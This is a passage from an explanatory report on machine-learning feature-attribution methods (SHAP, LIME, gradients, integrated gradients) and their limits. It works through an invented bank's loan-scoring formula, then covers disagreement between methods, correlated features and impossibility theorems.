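φ(I) = 1/3·(0.3 − 0.4) + 1/6·(0.3 − 0.3) + 1/6·(0.2 − 0.3) + 1/3·(0.2 − 0.2) = −0.05

For the record, they are the empty set, {I}, {P} and {I, P}:

φ(D) = 1/3·(0.3 − 0.4) + 1/6·(0.3 − 0.3) + 1/6·(0.2 − 0.3) + 1/3·(0.2 − 0.2) = −0.05

For the district, they are the empty set, {I}, {D} and {I, D}:

φ(P) = 1/3·(0.3 − 0.4) + 1/6·(0.2 − 0.3) + 1/6·(0.2 − 0.3) + 1/3·(0.2 − 0.3) = −0.10

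The three values sum to −0.20, which is the applicant's score of 0.2 minus the average of 0.4. The district lowers the expected score by 0.1 whenever the clerk learns it. Income and record together lower it by 0.1, and the whole drop happens when the clerk learns the first of the two. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −0.05. The district's value can also be checked directly. Lundberg and Lee show that if a feature enters a formula only as an added term w·x and is independent of the others, its SHAP value is w times the difference between x and its average, which here is 0.2·(0 − 0.5) = −0.10.

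SHAP's main selling point is a theorem. Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a constant plus one term per feature, and listed three properties that such an explanation should have:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the terms add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

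They proved that only Shapley values have all three. LIME with its usual weights does not, as in the example of the invented bank, where its formula gave the applicant 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The theorem determines how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen v, but Sarpong and Commey stress that it does not determine which v to choose. None of the three properties requires that changing a high-scoring feature would change the decision.

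The scores also describe only the model they were computed for. Salih and colleagues trained four models on data from 1,500 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study, to identify who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but their SHAP rankings were not all the same. Body mass index came last in two of the models, third in another and seventh in the fourth. A doctor who read one of these rankings as a list of what causes heart attacks would make the mistake that Ragodos and colleagues found in many business papers.

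### Why software approximates SHAP

An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features, and M features have 2ᴹ sets. SCHUFA's current score uses twelve criteria, which have 4,096 sets, a manageable number. Its old score used 250, and the number of sets has 76 digits. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, so most software that reports SHAP values estimates them.

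One way is to draw random orders and average over those. Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived from LIME. They showed that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weight with

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s)·s·(M − s) ]

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. When s is 0 or M the weight is infinite, which forces the fitted formula to match the population average and the actual output exactly. In practice, the software fits the formula to a sample of the possible sets.

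A third method, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly, without going through the sets one by one, but it works only for models built from these trees. Gradient boosting, which usually adds up many small trees, was the most common type of model in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of all uses. This may partly explain why so many financial firms chose SHAP.

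### Gradients and saliency maps

For a neural network, a faster way to test each input's effect is to calculate a gradient. The gradient with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Training a neural network already involves calculating gradients, so the same method can produce one for every input in a single pass.

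Saliency maps apply this to images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the network's score for one class, such as "dog", and calculated its gradient with respect to the three colour values of each pixel. They ignored the signs, kept the largest of the three numbers, and displayed it as that pixel's brightness. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. The maps helped to locate objects, even though the network had learned only from labels for whole pictures. Raw saliency maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad smooths them by averaging the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM works on one of the network's last layers and marks whole regions instead of pixels.

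In the loan formula, the gradient for income is 0.4·D, which is 0 for this applicant. The gradient for the record is 0.4·I, also 0, and the gradient for the district is 0.2. These match the one-at-a-time changes because the formula is a straight line in each feature when the other two stay fixed. In a curved model, the two methods can give different results.

The gradient can miss important features because it measures only the effect of small changes to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only reason the output is 1. If a credit score stopped rising with income above some ceiling, the gradient would likewise give income zero importance for an applicant above that ceiling, even though income had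 raised the applicant's score.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed collecting the gradients along a whole route. The method starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that represents the absence of anything notable, and moves in a straight line to the actual case x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual case. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline to the actual case. In the example with the ceiling, starting from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the change is 2, so x correctly gets a score of 1.

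The baseline for the loan applicant can be the population average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). No real applicant could match this baseline, since a person can't have half a clean record, but the formula still returns 0.4 for it. Each feature then changes from 0.5 to 0, a difference of −0.5, and its value along the way is 0.5·(1 − α).

- Income: the gradient is 0.4·D = 0.2·(1 − α), which averages 0.1 over the route, so the score is −0.5·0.1 = −0.05.
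- Record: −0.05, by the same calculation.
- District: the gradient is always 0.2, so the score is −0.5·0.2 = −0.10.

These scores match the SHAP values for two reasons. First, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging over the population has the same effect as plugging in the average applicant if features are independent and the formula contains only products of different features. Second, both methods split the effect of a product of two features equally between those features.

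Outside such simple formulas, the two methods can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the case. The Shapley rule assigns half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

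The researchers who developed integrated gradients defended it with axioms because they could not find a test they trusted. When an altered image produced a strange result, the cause could be the explanation method, the model, or an image unlike any in the training data. One of their axioms, completeness, is the same as SHAP's local accuracy except that it uses the baseline's output instead of the average output. Another requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical scores, even if they are built differently. A third requires that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get the same score. They proved that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from the baseline, only the one that uses a straight line always satisfies the third axiom.

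In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and developers can check that the scores add up as they should. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline. They also applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given protein. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

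A decision tree's output jumps in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A bank that uses gradient-boosted trees for lending therefore cannot use integrated gradients, despite the similar name.

### How the methods deal with features that work together

Recent surveys classify the methods by the choices built into them. Sarpong and Commey distinguish Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, gradient methods, and perturbation methods, which include LIME and occlusion. In their view, all of these methods make assumptions, and a score can be interpreted only in light of them. Fumagalli and colleagues sort the methods by how they treat interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination.

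They define three kinds of effect. A pure effect is what a feature adds when no other feature is known, and a full effect is what it adds when all the others are known. The Shapley value lies between the two. They call it a partial effect because it divides each interaction equally among the features involved. Occlusion measures a full effect. For the applicant's income, the values of v above give a pure effect of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, a partial effect of −0.05 and a full effect of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. For the district, all three are −0.1.

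They also took a model that rates the mood of film reviews and gave it the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". By itself, the word "but" made the rating more negative. Its Shapley value was still positive, because combined with "bad" and "enjoyable" it signals that the criticism is about to be reversed.

Pure and full effects also take far less computation, since each needs only two values of v, while an exact partial effect needs all of them. If a feature's pure and full effects differ, the feature interacts with at least one other. A bank that published both figures for income would at least show the applicant that income's effect depends on other features, which the single figure of −0.05 does not show.

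### The scores and the refusal

| Method | Income | Record | District | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | How much would the score change if only this feature were different? |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | How fast would the score change if this feature moved very slightly? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | How much does this feature add in the linear formula that best fits the model's outputs for the altered inputs? |
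| SHAP | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | How much does learning this feature move the expected score, averaged over all orders of learning the features? |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | How much of the score's difference from the baseline builds up through this feature as all features move there together? |

The signs differ because the first three rows show what the applicant would gain by going from 0 to 1, while the last two show what the applicant loses by having a 0 instead of the average.

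LIME scores the three features equally, and every other method ranks the district first. Yet the applicant would still be refused after moving to a low-risk district, with a model output of 0.4. An adequate income and a clean record together would raise the output to 0.6 and reverse the refusal.

The calculations are all correct, but they explain the score, and the refusal also depends on the threshold, which appears in none of the formulas. If the bank applied SHAP to the decision instead, the district would get exactly 0. A list with one number per feature also cannot show that income and record have to improve together. Sundararajan and colleagues said that their work on integrated gradients had not addressed how features interact or what logic the network follows. A counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have reversed the decision, would mention income and record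 and leave out the district.

A bank that picked the reason for its refusal letters by the worst SHAP value would blame the district.

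## Why do different methods give different reasons for the same decision?

If the bank used LIME with equal weights instead of SHAP, it would have no main reason to give in the refusal letter, because income, record and district would tie. Data scientists often find that methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They were concerned when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in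 another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS data about 4,937 defendants. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the two feature rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The conflicts were worse on a German credit dataset, which has twenty features instead of seven. But some pairs nearly always agreed, and on photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP produced almost the same rankings. This pattern suggests that the disagreements have specific causes, and researchers have since identified several.

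### Settings

Two analysts who use the same method can get different scores, because each method has settings to choose. In LIME, the main one is how quickly the weight of an altered copy falls with its distance from the original. In integrated gradients, it is the baseline. The refused applicant has 0 on all three features, and the model is still 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P.

| Method and setting | Income | Record | District |
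|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LIME, weight falls to a quarter with each changed feature | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| LIME, almost all weight on the nearest copies | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients from the average applicant (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Integrated gradients from the ideal applicant (1, 1, 1) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The LIME score for income shrinks because a higher income helps only applicants with a clean record, and most of the nearest copies don't have one. The score for district stays at 0.2 because a low-risk district adds the same amount to every application.

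With the ideal applicant as the baseline, the gap to explain is 0.6 instead of 0.2. Along the line from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 0), the gradient for income is 0.4·(1 − α), which averages 0.2. Income changes by −1, so its score is −0.2. The record gets the same score by the same calculation. The district has a constant gradient of 0.2 and also changes by −1, so its score is −0.2 too. The district now accounts for a third of the gap, down from half.

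One baseline compares the applicant with a typical customer and the other with a perfect one, and neither is wrong. If the baseline for an image is all black, a black pixel always scores 0 because it matches the baseline, even if the model recognised the object by its dark colour.

SHAP has a similar setting, the population used to calculate the average. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with two groups of people. Comparing one person with her own group instead of with everybody moved almost all the importance from one feature to the other.

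Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods rest on different choices of this kind, their disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. That is mostly right but a little too strong, because the disagreement also depends on the model. If the bank's formula simply added up its features, LIME would give the same scores at every weighting. An analyst who sees income's score fall from 0.2 to 0 as the weighting changes therefore learns that income works in combination with another feature, which no single row of the table shows.

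### Chance and rounded ages

LIME and the usual version of SHAP both rely on random samples, so running the same program twice can give different scores. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation. Patel trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict from US census data who earned more than $50,000. Patel then kept the model fixed, explained its outputs for 120 people several times, and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than SHAP. The two methods had different computing budgets, so the ratio applies only to those settings. More samples would reduce this kind of disagreement.

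Patel also tested how explanations change when engineers record age bands instead of exact ages. In one version with three bands, the model treated everybody from 44 to 90 as 67. Across six ways of forming the bands, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class, but their SHAP score for age changed by more than rerunning the program would normally change it. The ranking of the features hardly changed, so a letter that listed only the top three would have stayed the same.

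The scores changed because the model received different information, so it would be unfair to blame SHAP. Patel proves that rounding the ages produces exactly the same SHAP scores as explaining the original model for people who really have the rounded ages. But a customer who reads "age: −0.04" will still think the number is about her age, when it is about the age band someone put her in.

### Features that go together

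The hardest disagreements to resolve come from correlated features. Take an even simpler bank, whose formula is

score = 0.2·P

where P is again a low-risk district. Each applicant also has a trait E, say ethnicity, with 1 for the majority and 0 for a minority. The formula does not use E. But the town is completely segregated, so E always equals P. Half the applicants have 1 on both and half have 0 on both. The average score is 0.1, and an applicant with 0 on both scores 0, so SHAP has −0.10 to divide between the two features.

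How SHAP divides the −0.10 between P and E depends on how it fills in unknown features. One version ignores the correlation and draws them from the whole population, whatever the known features are. If the clerk learns only that E is 0, the district could still be either kind, so the expected score stays at 0.1. Learning P lowers it to 0, so P gets −0.10 and E gets 0.

The other version accounts for the correlation by averaging only over people who share the known values. A clerk who learns that E is 0 then also knows that P is 0, so the expected score drops to 0 at once. The method assigns the whole drop to whichever feature the clerk learns first. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −0.05.

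Researchers call these the interventional (or marginal) and conditional (or observational) versions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both are legitimate. The interventional version is true to the model, because a feature that the model ignores always gets 0. The conditional version is true to the data, because it gives credit to any feature that carries information about the output. Lundberg and Lee's formula is the conditional version, and their shortcut is the interventional one.

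Chen and colleagues tested each version on a task that suits it. For loans, they trained a linear model to predict default, then reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly how much resetting a feature changes the prediction. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

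Each version also has a defect. The interventional one runs the model on people who do not exist, such as a minority applicant in a low-risk district. The bank's formula still works for such a person, but a trained model has to extrapolate because its training data included no one like them. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where some of the inputs used for the averages lie well outside the training data.

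The conditional version gives scores that depend on which unused facts the analyst includes. Without E on the list, the district would get the full −0.10 again. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect with a model that predicted deaths from health survey data without using body mass index. When they added the index to the list of features to explain, it received some of the importance, and the other features received less.

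No way of dividing −0.10 can establish whether the bank discriminated against the minority. The interventional score of 0 for E is correct about the formula, yet the formula gives every minority applicant 0 and every majority applicant 0.2. The conditional score of −0.05 hints at this gap, and Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to look for hidden reliance on a trait that the developers left out. But the score would be −0.05 whether the bank had picked the district because it predicts default or because it wanted a stand-in for ethnicity. Comparing the formula's average output for the two groups reveals the gap more directly than either score. Whether the gap is discrimination depends on the bank's reasons, how well the district predicts repayment, and what the law forbids.

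### A test at the Bank of England

Real features are rarely identical, but they are often mildly correlated. In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Bank of England analysts Cickovic and Serafino simulated how such correlation affects four popular methods. They were writing on the Bank's staff blog, where authors express their own views. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the analysts knew how much each feature mattered. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. The typical correlation was only about 0.20, though a few were stronger.

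They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network on each dataset, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when a feature's values are shuffled. They repeated everything 500 times and scored how closely the order of the top ten features matched the true order, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation.

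With independent features, every method came close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, a feature truly among the top three dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no influence took its place. A bank has only one dataset, not 500, so it cannot tell whether its own result is a good one or a bad one.

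Cickovic and Serafino take this to mean that such methods are unreliable guides to what drives a model's behaviour. Their test supports a narrower conclusion. They marked the rankings against the weights that generated the data, and a trained model may not use those weights. When two features carry similar information, a model can lean on the wrong one and still predict well, and a method that faithfully reported this would lose marks. The simulation is strong evidence against using the scores to find out what causes defaults. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores describe the model. (The linear regression is a partial exception, since with 50,000 rows it should come close to the true weights.)

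Testing whether an explanation method is accurate requires correct answers taken from the model itself. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) includes such a test, on a readable model whose exact feature importances anyone can look up. The agreement between SHAP's ranking and the exact one, on a similar scale, rose from 0.72 with 25 explained cases to 0.87 with 500. LIME's agreement stayed at about 0.63 however many cases it explained, and it got several of the ten strongest features wrong. LIME may have done worse partly because its scores are slopes, while the model's importances are contributions.

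Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting one score for each group of related features. In the segregated town, district and ethnicity together get −0.10 under both versions of SHAP, which removes the dispute about how to split the score, but the group score doesn't show which of the two features the formula uses. Cickovic and Serafino admit that with many correlated features, even choosing the groups can require substantial research. They also consider the conditional version too resource-intensive and too fragile for routine use, so most banks will get the interventional one.

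### Can anyone say which method is best?

When explanations conflict, data scientists have mostly chosen between them by habit. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how new it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because it leads people to choose plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model.

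*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that there is usually no known correct set of scores to compare a method's scores with, so no metric can establish how good the method is. More recent benchmarks get around this in different ways, but they have not identified a best method.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, start from the idea that a good description of a model should let you rebuild its predictions. For 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, they turned each method's output into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the result with the model's predictions on new data. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, as their mathematics predicts. On real data with correlated features, SHAP did better. They also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that two established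 quality metrics, which favor short and concentrated explanations, gave the damaged versions better scores.

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested explanation methods on artificial data where the relevant features were known. When the answer was a plain weighted sum, LIME identified those features more accurately than SHAP (92% against 80%). When features mattered only in combination, LIME fell to 37% and SHAP to 48%. Katakam's new method did best on most of the measures. On real income and credit data, the test was how much accuracy a model lost when its top-ranked features were removed. All five methods scored nearly the same, and Katakam's came last on the income data.

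Some methods also seem to be biased towards certain positions or symbols in a text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language models to classify random strings of full stops and commas that had been labelled at random. There was nothing to learn, so no position or symbol should have stood out. Yet with one of the models, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text, and integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. Retraining from a different random start changed the pattern, so the bias does not come from the method alone. Kamp and colleagues also found signs that the method which differs most from the others is the most biased. A method that disagrees with the rest therefore deserves a closer check, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a fault.

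LIME is a poor choice for a lender whose model relies on combinations of features. Any method that assumes features are independent is also a poor choice if they are strongly correlated and the lender's question is about the world rather than the model. The lender can't use these results to choose between two sensible baselines.

### When the bank chooses

A developer looking for errors can run three methods and investigate where they disagree. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, because the person who produces the explanation and the person who uses it want the same thing. They contrast it with an adversarial context, such as a refused loan. The customer may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank would like one that gives no grounds for a challenge. The bank also chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference population.

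*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that when many explanations are technically correct, a provider can choose the convenient ones and still appear to comply with the rules. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that even auditors with full access to the procedure may be unable to tell whether a provider has cherry-picked its explanations. They recommend standardised, reproducible procedures instead of detection afterwards.

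Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can say that the bank picked the wrong one. The invented bank supports the first claim but not the second. Its formula is completely known, and there is still no single correct way to divide the applicant's score among three features. But some facts about the refusal do not depend on the method. A letter implying that a low-risk district would have reversed it would be misleading whichever method the bank had used.

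They also argue that explanations are redundant for an examiner. Checking whether an explanation has anything to do with the model requires running the model, and an examiner who can run it can test for discrimination directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help the applicant, who cannot run the model and has only the letter.

As a partial remedy, the bank, or preferably its regulator, could set and publish the method, baseline and reference population before the first application arrives. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices in research papers. A fixed rule would stop the bank from choosing a method to get the reason it wants each time it refuses someone, although a bank that writes its own rule could still pick one that generally suits it.

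## What does a feature-importance score tell us about how the model behaves?

### Two banks with the same explanation

Suppose a second bank scores the same three features with a different formula:

score = 0.2 + 0.1·I + 0.1·D + 0.2·P

The second bank has the same kind of applicants, threshold (0.55) and average score (0.4) as the first. The applicant with 0 on all three features again scores 0.2. Because the formula is a plain sum, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. That gives 0.1·(0 − 0.5) = −0.05 for income and the same for the record. The district's term is the same as in the first bank's formula, so its value is still −0.10. The first bank's formula, 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P, gave exactly the same three SHAP values.

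| What the applicant improves | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2, refused | 0.2, refused |
| Income | 0.2, refused | 0.3, refused |
| District | 0.4, refused | 0.4, refused |
| Income and record | 0.6, approved | 0.4, refused |
| All three | 0.8, approved | 0.6, approved |

If the applicant improved both income and record, the first bank would approve the loan but the second would not. Nobody could predict this difference from the two explanations, because they are identical. Both sets of SHAP values are correct. Each value is an average over many combinations of features, and two formulas can have the same averages but give different results for the combination that matters to the applicant.

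Integrated gradients, starting from the average applicant, also gives the same scores for both banks. Plain gradients differ between them, at 0, 0 and 0.2 for the first bank and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the second. But the first bank's applicant would conclude from the two zeros that income and record are not worth improving, when improving both would secure the loan.

### One score, opposite behaviours

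The two banks are a special case of a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average or baseline output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

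The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near one case, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Call the probability of a correct answer "sensitivity" when one description is true and "specificity" when the other is, counting in each case the model on which the person does worst. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

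Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would reach exactly 1, with a half for each.

When a model uses only income, completeness requires income's score to equal the applicant's output minus the average output. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is +0.1. Near the applicant's income, the output could rise in one model and fall in another, with both giving the applicant 0.5. We can adjust each model's outputs for much richer and much poorer people until its average is 0.4, so income's score is +0.1 in both. Any rule that uses the score to tell whether the output is rising or falling is therefore wrong about one of them. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

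The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously in a neighbourhood around the case, and some of the reference population must lie outside that neighbourhood. The two banks' yes-or-no features do not meet this condition, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof also works for features with more than a few values. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most methods describe linear models correctly.

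Because a guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and sampled 20 cases per dataset. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising or lowering a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

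The image test was harsh because it evaluated individual pixels, whereas people read saliency maps by region. The results on tabular data are more worrying for lenders, although the experiments used small neural networks rather than the boosted trees that financial firms mostly use.

### Asking the model directly

The same paper shows that some questions can be answered reliably. The gradient always reveals whether a small enough change in one feature affects the model's output. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model on altered cases and check the outputs.

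Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. To find out whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, the analyst tries n random changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. A bank could easily do that for one model, but an applicant could not. Bordt and colleagues' advice to examiners has the same limit.

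*UNMASK* (2026) applies the same idea to models that classify texts. Its first step, which uses no importance scores, looks for superficial cues that the model may rely on. It takes texts that contain a cue but belong to a different class from the one the cue suggests. If the model predicts the suggested class more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, the method marks the cue as suspect and then tests it with altered texts.

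### Advice that has to jump

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a better scoring method could guide people who want a different decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) considered every possible method that returns one number per feature, including those not yet invented. The researchers interpreted the numbers as a direction of change, in which a person raises the features with positive numbers and lowers those with negative ones.

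"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust" proves that, for some continuous models, no feature-importance method can have two desirable properties at once. The first is sensitivity to recourse, which means that whenever a change of limited size would get the person a good enough result, the scores point towards such a change. The second is robustness, which means that a tiny difference between two people never makes the scores jump.

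The idea of the proof can be shown with one feature, x, and the model x². Suppose people want to raise the output by 1 and can move x by up to 2. Anyone below −0.75 has to move left, anyone above 0.75 has to move right, and anyone in between can go either way. For its sign to tell people which way to move, the score must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between, and a person at that point gets no direction even though moving either way would work.

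Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that checks profile pictures. Their model accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. When the two are equally bright, making the background darker or lighter would get the picture accepted. But SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same score, and changing every pixel equally leaves the contrast as it was, so the picture would still be rejected.

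The theorem assumes that people's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs and that they can change their inputs enough. It does not apply to every model. If the successful cases form a region without dents or holes (a convex set), pointing to the nearest successful case satisfies both demands. Few complex models have such a region, and adding a squared term to a linear model can bring the conflict back. When the demands conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness or give people a set of options instead of a single direction. Opposite advice to two nearly identical applicants may therefore be good advice for both.

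### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding test in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask whether the recipient of an explanation can conclude anything about the model's other predictions that they could not conclude from the decision alone.

Start with all the models the recipient considers possible, and keep those that give the observed output for this case. Call this set F_predict. Then remove every model that would have come with a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of other cases and list the patterns of predictions that each set allows on it. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

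Pr( F_explain on S allows fewer patterns than F_predict on S ) > 0

It is uninformative if every pattern that was possible before remains possible, whatever the size of the sample.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP (interventional) | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
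| Anchor: a rule that most cases it covers share this decision | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual: some case with the other decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the counterfactual is the nearest one |

The SHAP result holds because a person's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with that person. If the features are continuous, a randomly chosen other person almost never shares an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a separate, tiny compartment and predict anything there without affecting the first person's SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ compartments, and once the sample uses all of them, the SHAP values start to constrain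 the predictions. If the depth is unlimited, collecting explanations for any finite number of applicants does not solve this problem.

The definition counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability to later research. Real models also have a fixed size, but knowing that their size is limited may not help much. A tree of depth 20 can have over a million compartments, and the theorem does not measure how much an explanation of such a tree reveals.

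SHAP is informative in one setting similar to that of the invented banks, where features divide people into a limited number of cells and every cell contains some people. The applicant's SHAP values rule out many formulas, but not the second bank's. Günther and colleagues say that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being informative is not enough. They also show that interventional SHAP can become uninformative when features are perfectly correlated, because it then depends partly on the model's outputs for people who do not exist. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

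Nearest counterfactuals perform best in the table, and they also distinguish the two banks. The smallest change that gets the applicant a loan is to improve income and record at the first bank, and all three features at the second. In practice, though, software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

### Scrambling the network

Experiments can test whether these methods work on actual models. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. The best-known experiment, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network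 until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, which leaves it no better than chance on new images.

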